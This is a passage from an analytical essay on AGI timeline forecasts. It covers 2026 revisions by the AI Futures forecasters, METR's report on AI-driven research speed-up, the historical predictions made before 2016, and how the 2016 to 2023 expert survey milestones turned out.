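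Halstead and Lifland both allow for a break. Halstead's version of the full model gave AC a nearly 90% chance of arriving by January 2035, but he cut this to 80% because the model might leave out obstacles that nobody has thought of. Lifland gave a 10% chance that AC will arrive after October 2070. No setting of the simple formula produces a tail that long, so the 10% reflects his doubts about the model.

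### The revisions from April 2025 to November 2026

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | | |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

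Except in the last row, these are median dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the year Kokotajlo, the main author of *AI 2027*, considered most likely, but that his median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project and his co-authors' medians were later.

By the start of 2026, the forecasts had moved later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that events were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. TED-AI cannot come before AC in the model, so Lifland's median for AGI at that time must have been 2032 or later, not far from the 2035 to 2040 window.

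The dates moved earlier again in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). One reason was that METR had released a new version of its time horizon measurements with a faster trend, and the newest models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for AC from a horizon of three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Part of the revision therefore came from a changed judgment about what full automation requires. Their dates for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

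The August changes were small for Lifland and larger for Kokotajlo. The two use the same model and talk to each other constantly, but Kokotajlo's 80% range for AC spanned about three years (January 2027 to April 2030), while Lifland's spanned about 43 years (June 2027 to October 2070).

In November the whole group moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect SAR in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast moved the most. His August median for AC alone was January 2030, and SAR can do everything AC can, so his SAR date came forward by at least two years.

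All these recent forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The forecasters made this clear only in August. Their earlier notes implied that the dates allowed for possible slowdowns, although some of them had assumed none. The assumption matters because the forecasters are themselves calling for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement. Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without a slowdown, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond then. The overall chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is then 45%, so the median date is after 2028.

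### METR's report on Anthropic

The November revision relied mostly on one report. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on a combined benchmark score before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

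METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Lifland and colleagues turn this into a single number. The extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They then estimate when SAR will arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Run the full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
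| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least weight. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November, and the other authors' versions gave even less. Keeping only the matching runs means relying on a small share of the model's runs, which its authors had thought very unlikely. If the 1.7 estimate is right, the model was wrong somewhere, and the same error could affect its later predictions. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem and still mostly give 2027, but they all assume that a trend only about a year old will continue.

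The 1.7 figure is uncertain. With METR's 80% guess, it ranges from 1.4 to 2.4 across the confidence interval. If AI contributed only 40% of the extra speed, the figure is less than 1.4. 凤凰网 reports that the published data support the doubling in benchmark gains, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind METR's main conclusions, saying it could help competitors speed up their research. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) adds that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in appearing to accelerate. METR is independent and saw the internal data, which partly answers that worry.

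### Erdil's median of 2040 and Patel's change of mind

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil debated Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026. He sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

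Erdil says the main disagreement is about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI researchers use a fixed supply of chips and real-world data so much more efficiently that each generation of AI speeds up the next, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil accepts that this could happen, but thinks the evidence is too weak to call it likely. Without it, progress depends on building more chips and collecting more data, which takes years. He still expects large advances in 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

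If an explosion before 2029 would lead to full automation almost at once, his two figures imply a 20% chance of full automation by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2040. That is about 10% a year for the next two years, then about 4% for each year that begins without it. The chance that full automation arrives from 2035 to 2040 is then only about 13%. Someone can therefore have a median of 2040 and still think AGI will probably arrive before 2035 or after 2040.

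Patel held a similar view earlier in 2026, when he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. But in Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

AI's progress in mathematics did the most to change Patel's mind. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is best at, because researchers can test whether an idea works and because persistence and wide reading help.

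He also cites evidence that AI is already doing a growing share of the research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 worth in one summer. The OpenAI figure measures spending, so it doesn't show how much faster the research went. Anthropic's estimate is more relevant, but a company can hand over a quarter of its work to AI and gain less than a quarter in speed if the remaining work becomes the bottleneck.

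Other people gave forecasts in the same months, and most are closer to Patel's than to Erdil's:

- John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thought in September that AI might need only three to four years to surpass top experts at all mental work done on a computer, according to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远*.
- The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports.
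- In another post, Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger puts SAR in 2027 a little below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report.

Podcasters and bloggers chose to feature these people during a surge of excitement, so they are not a representative sample of experts. The median forecast from LEAP experts that spring was much closer to Erdil's.

### Can AI research speed up without many more chips?

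Erdil's forecast depends on this question more than any other. One reason for doubt is that the benefits of some of the best ideas in AI only appear at large scale. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman discusses two such ideas: the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, and mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each piece of text. If a million automated researchers shared the same chips, each would have very little computing power for its experiments and might test such an idea, see no benefit and drop it.

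Patel uses the transformer to argue the opposite. Many researchers had found attention, its central mechanism, useful before the 2017 paper, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. AI systems that connect known ideas tirelessly might not miss such opportunities. The two arguments can both be true, because the idea was available early but proving its worth took computing power. Adding more AI systems as researchers supplies only ideas.

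Chips could also explain part of the acceleration that METR measured. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute was not a big part of it, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers the computing power that companies use for experiments a likely driver. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but became less comfortable with that position. If he is right, AI labour contributed less than METR's 80% guess, and the acceleration will last only as long as the supply of chips for experiments keeps growing quickly.

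The reply to this argument is that nobody has yet seen the slowdown it predicts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This finding is evidence against an immediate limit, but it is weaker evidence about a feedback loop that would have to run through many more generations of AI. Readers also cannot check the finding because of the redactions.

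### Does skill at AI research carry over to other work?

Even a perfect AI researcher is far from AGI. The AI Futures forecasters expect the step from SAR to TED-AI to be short, since they give TED-AI up to a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tadepalli argues that METR's report has no bearing on that step. People who forecast late dates mostly think that AI will lack data from fields outside AI research, and evidence that Anthropic's models improve faster on benchmarks should not change their minds. This seems right, so the AI Futures revision in November is better supported for SAR than for AGI.

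In the debate, Kokotajlo answers that AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will disappear fairly quickly once AI does all the research. AI would then learn flexibly from any kind of experience and so need less data from each profession. Tom Davidson of Forethought also thinks that a shortage of data would not stop an explosion. These arguments depend on automated researchers solving a problem that human researchers have worked on for years, though the automated ones would have far more labour to put into it.

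In September, Patel asked Schulman and two other researchers to name the most likely reason if no explosion has happened by 2036. The full conversation is Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, and 张 summarises the answers:

- Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, suggested that AI might excel on every benchmark and still fail to work well in the real world.
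- Schulman pointed to a repeating cycle in which a new model amazes people and then starts to seem dull, because it lacks judgment. It could repeat more times than people expect.
- Charlie O'Neill of Baseten suspected that AI will need a new basic method, and that current AI may be unable to invent it.

They may not expect the outcome they were explaining, and Schulman's own forecast is much earlier than 2036. But their answers describe what the world would probably look like if strong AGI arrived between 2035 and 2040.

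O'Neill's point has a parallel in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord observes that AI has begun to automate proofs, but there is little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability. He adds that AI companies care only whether a method works, and that deep learning has needed little new theory in the last fifteen years. This is a good argument that AI can speed up the current kind of research, but it doesn't answer O'Neill's doubt that such research will be enough.

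In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities. He calls the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work "totally wrong", but he has changed his mind about how soon AI research will fix the learning problem.

### Physical work

TED-AI could exist for years before strong AGI, which must also be able to do most physical work. In *Physical AI*, the investor Palihapitiya (2026) cites Anthropic research finding that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of US work time. This matters most for HLMI and FAOL, which have a cost condition that strong AGI lacks, but a figure that low suggests that robots also cannot yet do most physical work at all.

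Manufacturing may grow very fast. In October 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the company had begun early production on a line designed to make a million humanoid robots a year. At full speed, the line would match worldwide 2025 sales of full-size humanoids in under three days, so those sales must have been below about 8,200. The industry is therefore starting from a very small base. TED-AI would also be a superb robotics engineer, and Lifland already shortens his forecasts somewhat because AI could automate the design and production of hardware.

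Someone who expects TED-AI in 2030 and capable robots five years later would date strong AGI to 2035 without contradicting any of Patel's forecasts. This is probably the easiest way to get from an early date for mental work to a strong AGI date between 2035 and 2040.

A late date for job losses does not imply a late date for strong AGI. The computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He could be right even if strong AGI arrives in 2030, because strong AGI is defined by what a system can do, not by how quickly employers adopt it.

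### How the chance of an explosion changes the median

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts differ mostly because they give different probabilities to an early intelligence explosion. The table varies only that probability. It keeps the rest of Erdil's forecast as calculated above, with a chance of about 4% each year from 2029 that full automation arrives, if it has not already. It again assumes that an explosion brings full automation almost at once, so the dates are somewhat too early if robots take longer.

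| Chance of an explosion before 2029 | Median date for full automation |
|---|---|
| 0% | Autumn 2046 |
| 10% | End of 2043 |
| 20% (Erdil) | End of 2040 |
| 35% | Autumn 2035 |
| 40% | Summer 2033 |
| 50% | End of 2028 |

On these assumptions, a median from 2035 to 2040 requires a probability between 20% and 37%. Raising that probability from 20% to 50% brings the median forward by twelve years, far more than changing any input in the coding formula does. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed in their debate that their probabilities were not hugely different, although their median dates are more than a decade apart.

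## Predictions of human-level AI made before 2016

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion are almost as old as AI research. In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" (13 to 30 years), and that machines would then design better machines and take over all of science. For the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced this and many other early forecasts to their original sources.

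### Forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, is the most quoted forecaster of the period. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, he said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and he expected them to handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future". The journal *Operations Research* printed the lecture the next year, according to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon gave no year for that forecast, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and another would write music that critics took seriously. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years later than he predicted.

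Forecasts of human-level AI itself did no better:

| Forecaster | Made in | What machines would do | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1959 | Serve as a "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
| Simon | 1960 | Any work that people can do | 1980 |
| Good | 1962 | Set off explosive progress in science | 1978 |
| Good | 1965 | Far surpass the cleverest person at all mental work | End of 2000 |
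| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | Nearly everything the human intellect does | "Within a generation", so the 1990s |
| Good | 1970 | The same as in 1965 | 1984 to 2004 |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Match human intelligence | 2010 |

All these dates passed without such a machine. In 1965 Good said only that it was "more probable than not", so that miss counts for less than the others. Over eleven years, Good also moved his predicted date later, from about 1979 to about 1994.

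Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* gives the target year as 1985, probably because Simon reprinted the sentence in 1965. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as rough manual work. But comparative advantage doesn't require people to be better at anything. If a machine is ten times as productive as a person at accounting and twice as productive at gardening, it still makes sense for the machine to do the accounts and the person to do the garden. The passage therefore softens Simon's forecast about employment, but his forecast about technology was clear and wrong by at least 46 years.

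Another famous forecast may have been invented. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article had other serious errors. For example, it described a robot hurrying between offices, when the robot could barely travel down a straight corridor. Darrach also reported that other researchers thought such a machine would take 15 years rather than eight, which would have meant 1985, but that claim is no more reliable than the rest of the article.

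Some researchers were more sceptical. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, argued with Minsky and the AI pioneer John McCarthy at a 1961 panel and was not persuaded. Most early AI papers gave no date at all, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write one down. The famous predictions are therefore good evidence that some leading researchers were badly wrong, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

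### Michie's poll of 1972

The first known survey was much more cautious. The British AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. It asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence, and there seem to have been only five possible answers: 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 50 years and 42% chose more than 50. (Müller and Bostrom, whose own survey comes below, print slightly different figures as percentages, but theirs add up to 62 and are probably numbers of people.)

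In Michie's 1972 poll, 27% of respondents expected human-level AI by 1992, 32% expected it between then and 2022, and 42% expected it later. The first group was wrong, and so was the second, unless ChatGPT, released in November 2022, counts as human-level AI. The third group is right so far. When *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) examined the poll, almost three quarters of the answers could still have come true. By the end of 2022, most of the answers had failed.

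The size of the error depends on how one interprets the answer "50 years". Taken literally, it puts the median date at 2022. If strong AGI arrives between 2035 and 2040, the wait from 1972 will have been 63 to 68 years, about a third longer than the median respondent expected. But with so few options, people who expected 30 or 40 years probably also chose 50. If expectations in that group were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median date was about 2014, and the error would be over 20 years. Either way, the respondents were far more accurate than Simon had been twelve years earlier.

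By the early 1970s, some AI researchers had become cautious after seeing early programs fail to grow into anything more general. In a 1972 letter from Stanford University, McCarthy told Michie that nobody knew how long human-level AI would take because "some fundamental discoveries have yet to be made". Muehlhauser had found no example of such caution from McCarthy before 1977. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, called machines "still remote" from human-level thought.

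Muehlhauser counts only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992 in the standard collection, two of them by Moravec. All three extrapolated computer power to the level of the brain. AI boomed in the early 1980s, but companies were mostly buying "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow task.

### The surveys of 2009 to 2013

Surveys started again in 2005. In 2009, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*. Their median dates for a 50% chance of specific abilities were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Chatbots could almost certainly pass a third-grade exam by 2023, so the 2030 date was too late. People at AGI conferences tend to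 give early dates, and these attendees answered on paper and not anonymously.

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports the largest survey of researchers from this period. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 responded. They introduced the term HLMI, defining it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than ESPAI's.

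| Group | Answers | Response rate | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

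These dates are medians of individual answers. The overall median of 2040 matches the earliest group's because people from the AGI conferences gave 42% of the answers. The average of the four groups' dates is 2047, and Müller and Bostrom summarise the result as 2040 to 2050. They left out anyone who answered "never", which was 4% of people for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date, so the 90% dates are somewhat too early.

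The range is close to what experts say now, 13 years later. ESPAI's 2023 date was 2047, and in 2026 the median LEAP expert gave 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Both dates are for harder milestones than the earlier forecasts used, except that LEAP's leaves out physical work.

Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which kinds of research would contribute most. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 48% of respondents. Only 40% chose artificial neural networks, the basis of nearly all the progress since, and 36% chose large datasets. Many respondents must have reached a date without the right method in mind, so the agreement doesn't show that people in 2012 understood how AI would develop. The 10% dates have all passed, which is only weak evidence against the forecasts.

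### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the academic source most often cited for the claim that AI is always about twenty years away. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each of these 95 into a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year.

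He and Sotala then counted the years between when each prediction was made and the date it gave. Of 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of 33 they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The two concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting human-level AI, and that current predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

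They had a good reason to expect this. People become skilled at judgments when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody has had that feedback on a date for AGI. They also distinguish "grind", which takes a predictable amount of work, from "insight", which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasting AGI by extending a trend in computing power means treating it as grind.

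However, the comparison of experts and non-experts was a mistake, which AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces to a misread spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala agree. The column they used recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". An expert who gave an argument instead of an intuition therefore counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and three others were in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was among the experts.

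Armstrong sorted the predictions again by what people actually did:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, with people working directly on AGI the most optimistic and outsiders the most pessimistic. This removes the evidence that experts and outsiders answer alike, but it doesn't show who is right. Predictions still cluster at 10 to 25 years in every group except outsiders, though nearly two thirds of all predictions fall outside that range.

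The comparison with failed predictions is also weak because a prediction can fail only once its date has passed. By 2012, a prediction made in 1990 could have failed only if it was for 22 years ahead or less. Failed predictions will therefore mostly be short-range ones, regardless of how good the other predictions are.

AI Impacts also cleaned the data, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. It removed duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years and entries that were not about general AI, then added a few missing predictions, which left 65. Even this set is narrow. By Muehlhauser's categories, 46 of the 65 come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, or one blogger's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

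Both analyses also contradict the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a person's age and how far away they predicted AI was.

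### Is AGI always 20 years away?

If AGI is always predicted to be 20 years away, as a popular claim has it, the number of years ahead should not depend on when a prediction was made, whereas if people agreed on a fixed date, it would fall by one every year. In AI Impacts' cleaned data, the correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years ahead is 0.13, so the distance did not shrink and may have grown slightly. This supports the claim, although the typical distance was about 30 years rather than 20. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which is too short a period to reveal much. The six predictions from before 1980 all put AGI less than 30 years ahead, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

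These are also public statements, and people with a surprising date have more reason to make one. AI Impacts compared them with surveys of similar people and found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, though in about half the comparisons there was little difference. Surveys are therefore a better test:

| Survey | Who answered | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | Computer scientists | 2022 | 50 |
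| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 people in technology | 2085 | 80 |
| AI@50, 2006 | Guests at an AI anniversary conference | After 2056 | Over 50 |
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 attendees | 2040 | 31 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 attendees of a conference on AGI's impact | 2050 | 39 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | 72 attendees of AGI conferences | 2040 | 28 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2013 | 29 of the most cited AI authors | 2050 | 37 |

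None of these groups predicted that human-level AI was 20 years away. At AI@50, 41% of respondents thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years.

Much of the variation comes from who answered, so it is best to compare similar groups. People at AGI conferences predicted 2040 in both 2009 and 2012, so the predicted wait shrank by three years. The 2011 group, which overlapped with the 2009 group, predicted 2050. All three samples are small.

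Forecasts by technical AI researchers form a longer series. Between 1972 and 2013, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2022 to 2050, or about eight months later for each year that passed. The time remaining until that date shrank only from 50 years to 37, so it was mostly right to say in 2013 that the date kept receding. ESPAI's dates were 45 years ahead in 2016, about 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The increase in 2016 probably reflects ESPAI's more demanding definition. After 2016 the date stopped receding, and in 2023 it moved earlier.

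The shrinking distance between forecasts and the dates they predict could also reflect excitement. Around 1960, Simon and Good put human-level AI about 20 years away. Twelve years later, after disappointing progress, Michie's respondents put it 50 years away. The same could happen again if progress stalls. But the surveys no longer fit the claim that the date always recedes. In 2013, the most cited authors put human-level AI 37 years away. The same distance would have given 2060 in 2023, but researchers that year said 2047, even though they were forecasting a harder milestone.

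## How milestone forecasts from 2016 to 2024 turned out

Researchers and tournament forecasters have also predicted when AI would reach milestones much narrower than AGI, and many of those dates have now passed. Katja Grace's team hoped in 2016 that the milestones expected within a decade would provide "ground-truth evidence" about how reliable experts are, and that decade ended in mid-2026.

### The milestones of the 2016 survey

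Respondents to the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from winning at poker to writing a best-selling novel. Only 24 to 52 people gave estimates for each milestone, so these dates are less precise than the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

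Grace and colleagues give the wording and median date of each milestone, but there seems to be no agreed list of when AI reached them. The table covers the twelve milestones with the clearest outcomes. The dates in the third column are judgments based on well-known systems. "On time" means within one calendar year of the forecast.

| Milestone | 50% chance by | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
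| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | People still outplayed programs in the early 2020s | Late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019: Pluribus beat top professionals | On time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not yet | At least 4 years late |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023: GPT-4 | On time |
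| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | 2022: OpenAI's Whisper | 2 years early |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021: OpenAI's Codex | 3 years early |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | No known demonstration | At least 2 years late |
| Outplay professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | 2020: DeepMind's Agent57 | 5 years early |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | 2023: GPT-4 | 3 years early |
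| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2023: GPT-4 | 3 years early |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets | 2028 | 2026: reported robot half marathon in about 50 minutes | 2 years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025: DeepSeekMath-V2 | 25 years early |

Seven milestones came early, two on time and three are late. This count exaggerates how cautious the researchers were, because a milestone due in 2050 can only be counted now if it came early. Among the ten milestones due by the end of 2026, five came early, two on time and three are late.

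AI reached seven of those ten milestones before the date by which respondents gave it a 50% chance of doing so. If the forecasts were well calibrated, an average of five would come early. Seven or more would come early about 17% of the time even if the milestones were independent, so this record doesn't show that the researchers were biased. The milestones also aren't independent, because four of the seven came from language models, which hardly anyone in 2016 expected to be so useful. Those four therefore partly reflect the same surprise.

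The three late milestones all involve handling objects, although in Angry Birds the objects are simulated. The evidence of a miss is strongest for laundry. Respondents expected robots to fold it in less than six years, and more than ten have passed. If Ege Erdil is right that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, the wait will have been about twice as long as respondents expected.

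Robots have done better at running, which doesn't require them to pick up a crumpled shirt and find its sleeves. In the Beijing half marathon in April 2026, the winning robot's reported time would beat the human world record. At that pace, 5 km would take about 12 minutes, which is also faster than any person has run that distance. Two other physical milestones are not yet due. The 2016 respondents forecast truck driving for 2027, and the 2023 respondents forecast the wiring of a new house for 2040.

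### Why people dispute what is "feasible"

The surveys asked when each task would become feasible, which is hard to observe. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible once a leading, well-funded lab could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. Respondents were supposed to ignore whether any lab would try.

A successful demonstration therefore gives only the latest possible date at which a milestone became feasible. If DeepMind needed less than a year to build Agent57, the Atari milestone was feasible in 2019, before it was demonstrated. Milestones that the table lists as early may have become feasible even earlier than it suggests.

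The lack of a demonstration is also only weak evidence that a task was infeasible. Angry Birds had the nearest date of all 32 milestones, but few large labs had any reason to work on it. A large lab might have succeeded by 2019 with a year of effort. The same applies to LEGO. Lack of effort is a less plausible explanation for laundry, because several well-funded robotics companies have worked on it and shown robots folding clothes, but too slowly or unreliably to match a shop employee.

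People also disagree about whether a result meets the required standard. One milestone, with a median forecast of 2022, was to beat the best human players at the strategy game StarCraft II at least half the time. In October 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, but it had not shown that it could regularly beat the best players. DeepMind then moved on to other work. Someone who thinks another year of training would have been enough would call this milestone about three years early, while someone who insists on a demonstration would call it late.

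Other descriptions are hard to test. One milestone, forecast for 2024, was an AI telephone banker that could match human operators "without annoying customers more than humans". Many banks use AI on their phone lines, but measuring annoyance fairly would require customers to call both kinds of operator with the same problems.

The most important dispute is about mathematical research. The 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2059 AI would routinely and autonomously prove theorems worthy of top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". AI systems have now proved many results that would qualify, but mathematicians had posed most of the problems. The philosopher Toby Ord has observed that AI has shown little ability to ask powerful questions, which applies directly to the last part of the milestone. The milestone was met more than 30 years early if only the proofs count,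 but it is still open under the full wording.

### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

Grace's team asked about the same 32 tasks again in 2022 and 2023, with small edits, and added seven new ones in 2023. They kept old tasks on the list whether or not they thought AI could already do them. The curve-fitting method also starts every forecast at 0% on the day of the survey, so it can't record that a task has already been done. For tasks such as the Atari one, the later dates therefore mostly show that respondents hadn't heard of the result, didn't accept it or had to enter a future date anyway, so they aren't real forecasts.

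The 2022 survey ran from June to August (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022), ending about three months before the release of ChatGPT. Its dates for the 32 tasks were on average one year later than the 2023 survey's, so its forecasts were slightly less accurate for tasks that came early and slightly more accurate for those that came late.

The new tasks and the most distant ones give the best test of the 2023 survey:

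| Task in the 2023 survey | 50% chance by | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment processing site from scratch | 2028 or sooner | Probably met |
| Download and fine-tune a language model without help | 2028 or sooner | Probably met |
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 2035 | Disputed |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not met |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 2042 | Disputed |
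| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2045 | Met for proofs; disputed on the full 2016 wording |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2050 | Met in 2026 |

The first two are judgments based on what coding agents could do by mid-2026. The machine learning papers are harder to judge. In 2025 a paper written by an AI system from Sakana AI passed peer review at a conference workshop, but workshops have lower standards than main conferences. AI has since taken over part of the research at leading companies, much of which they don't publish.

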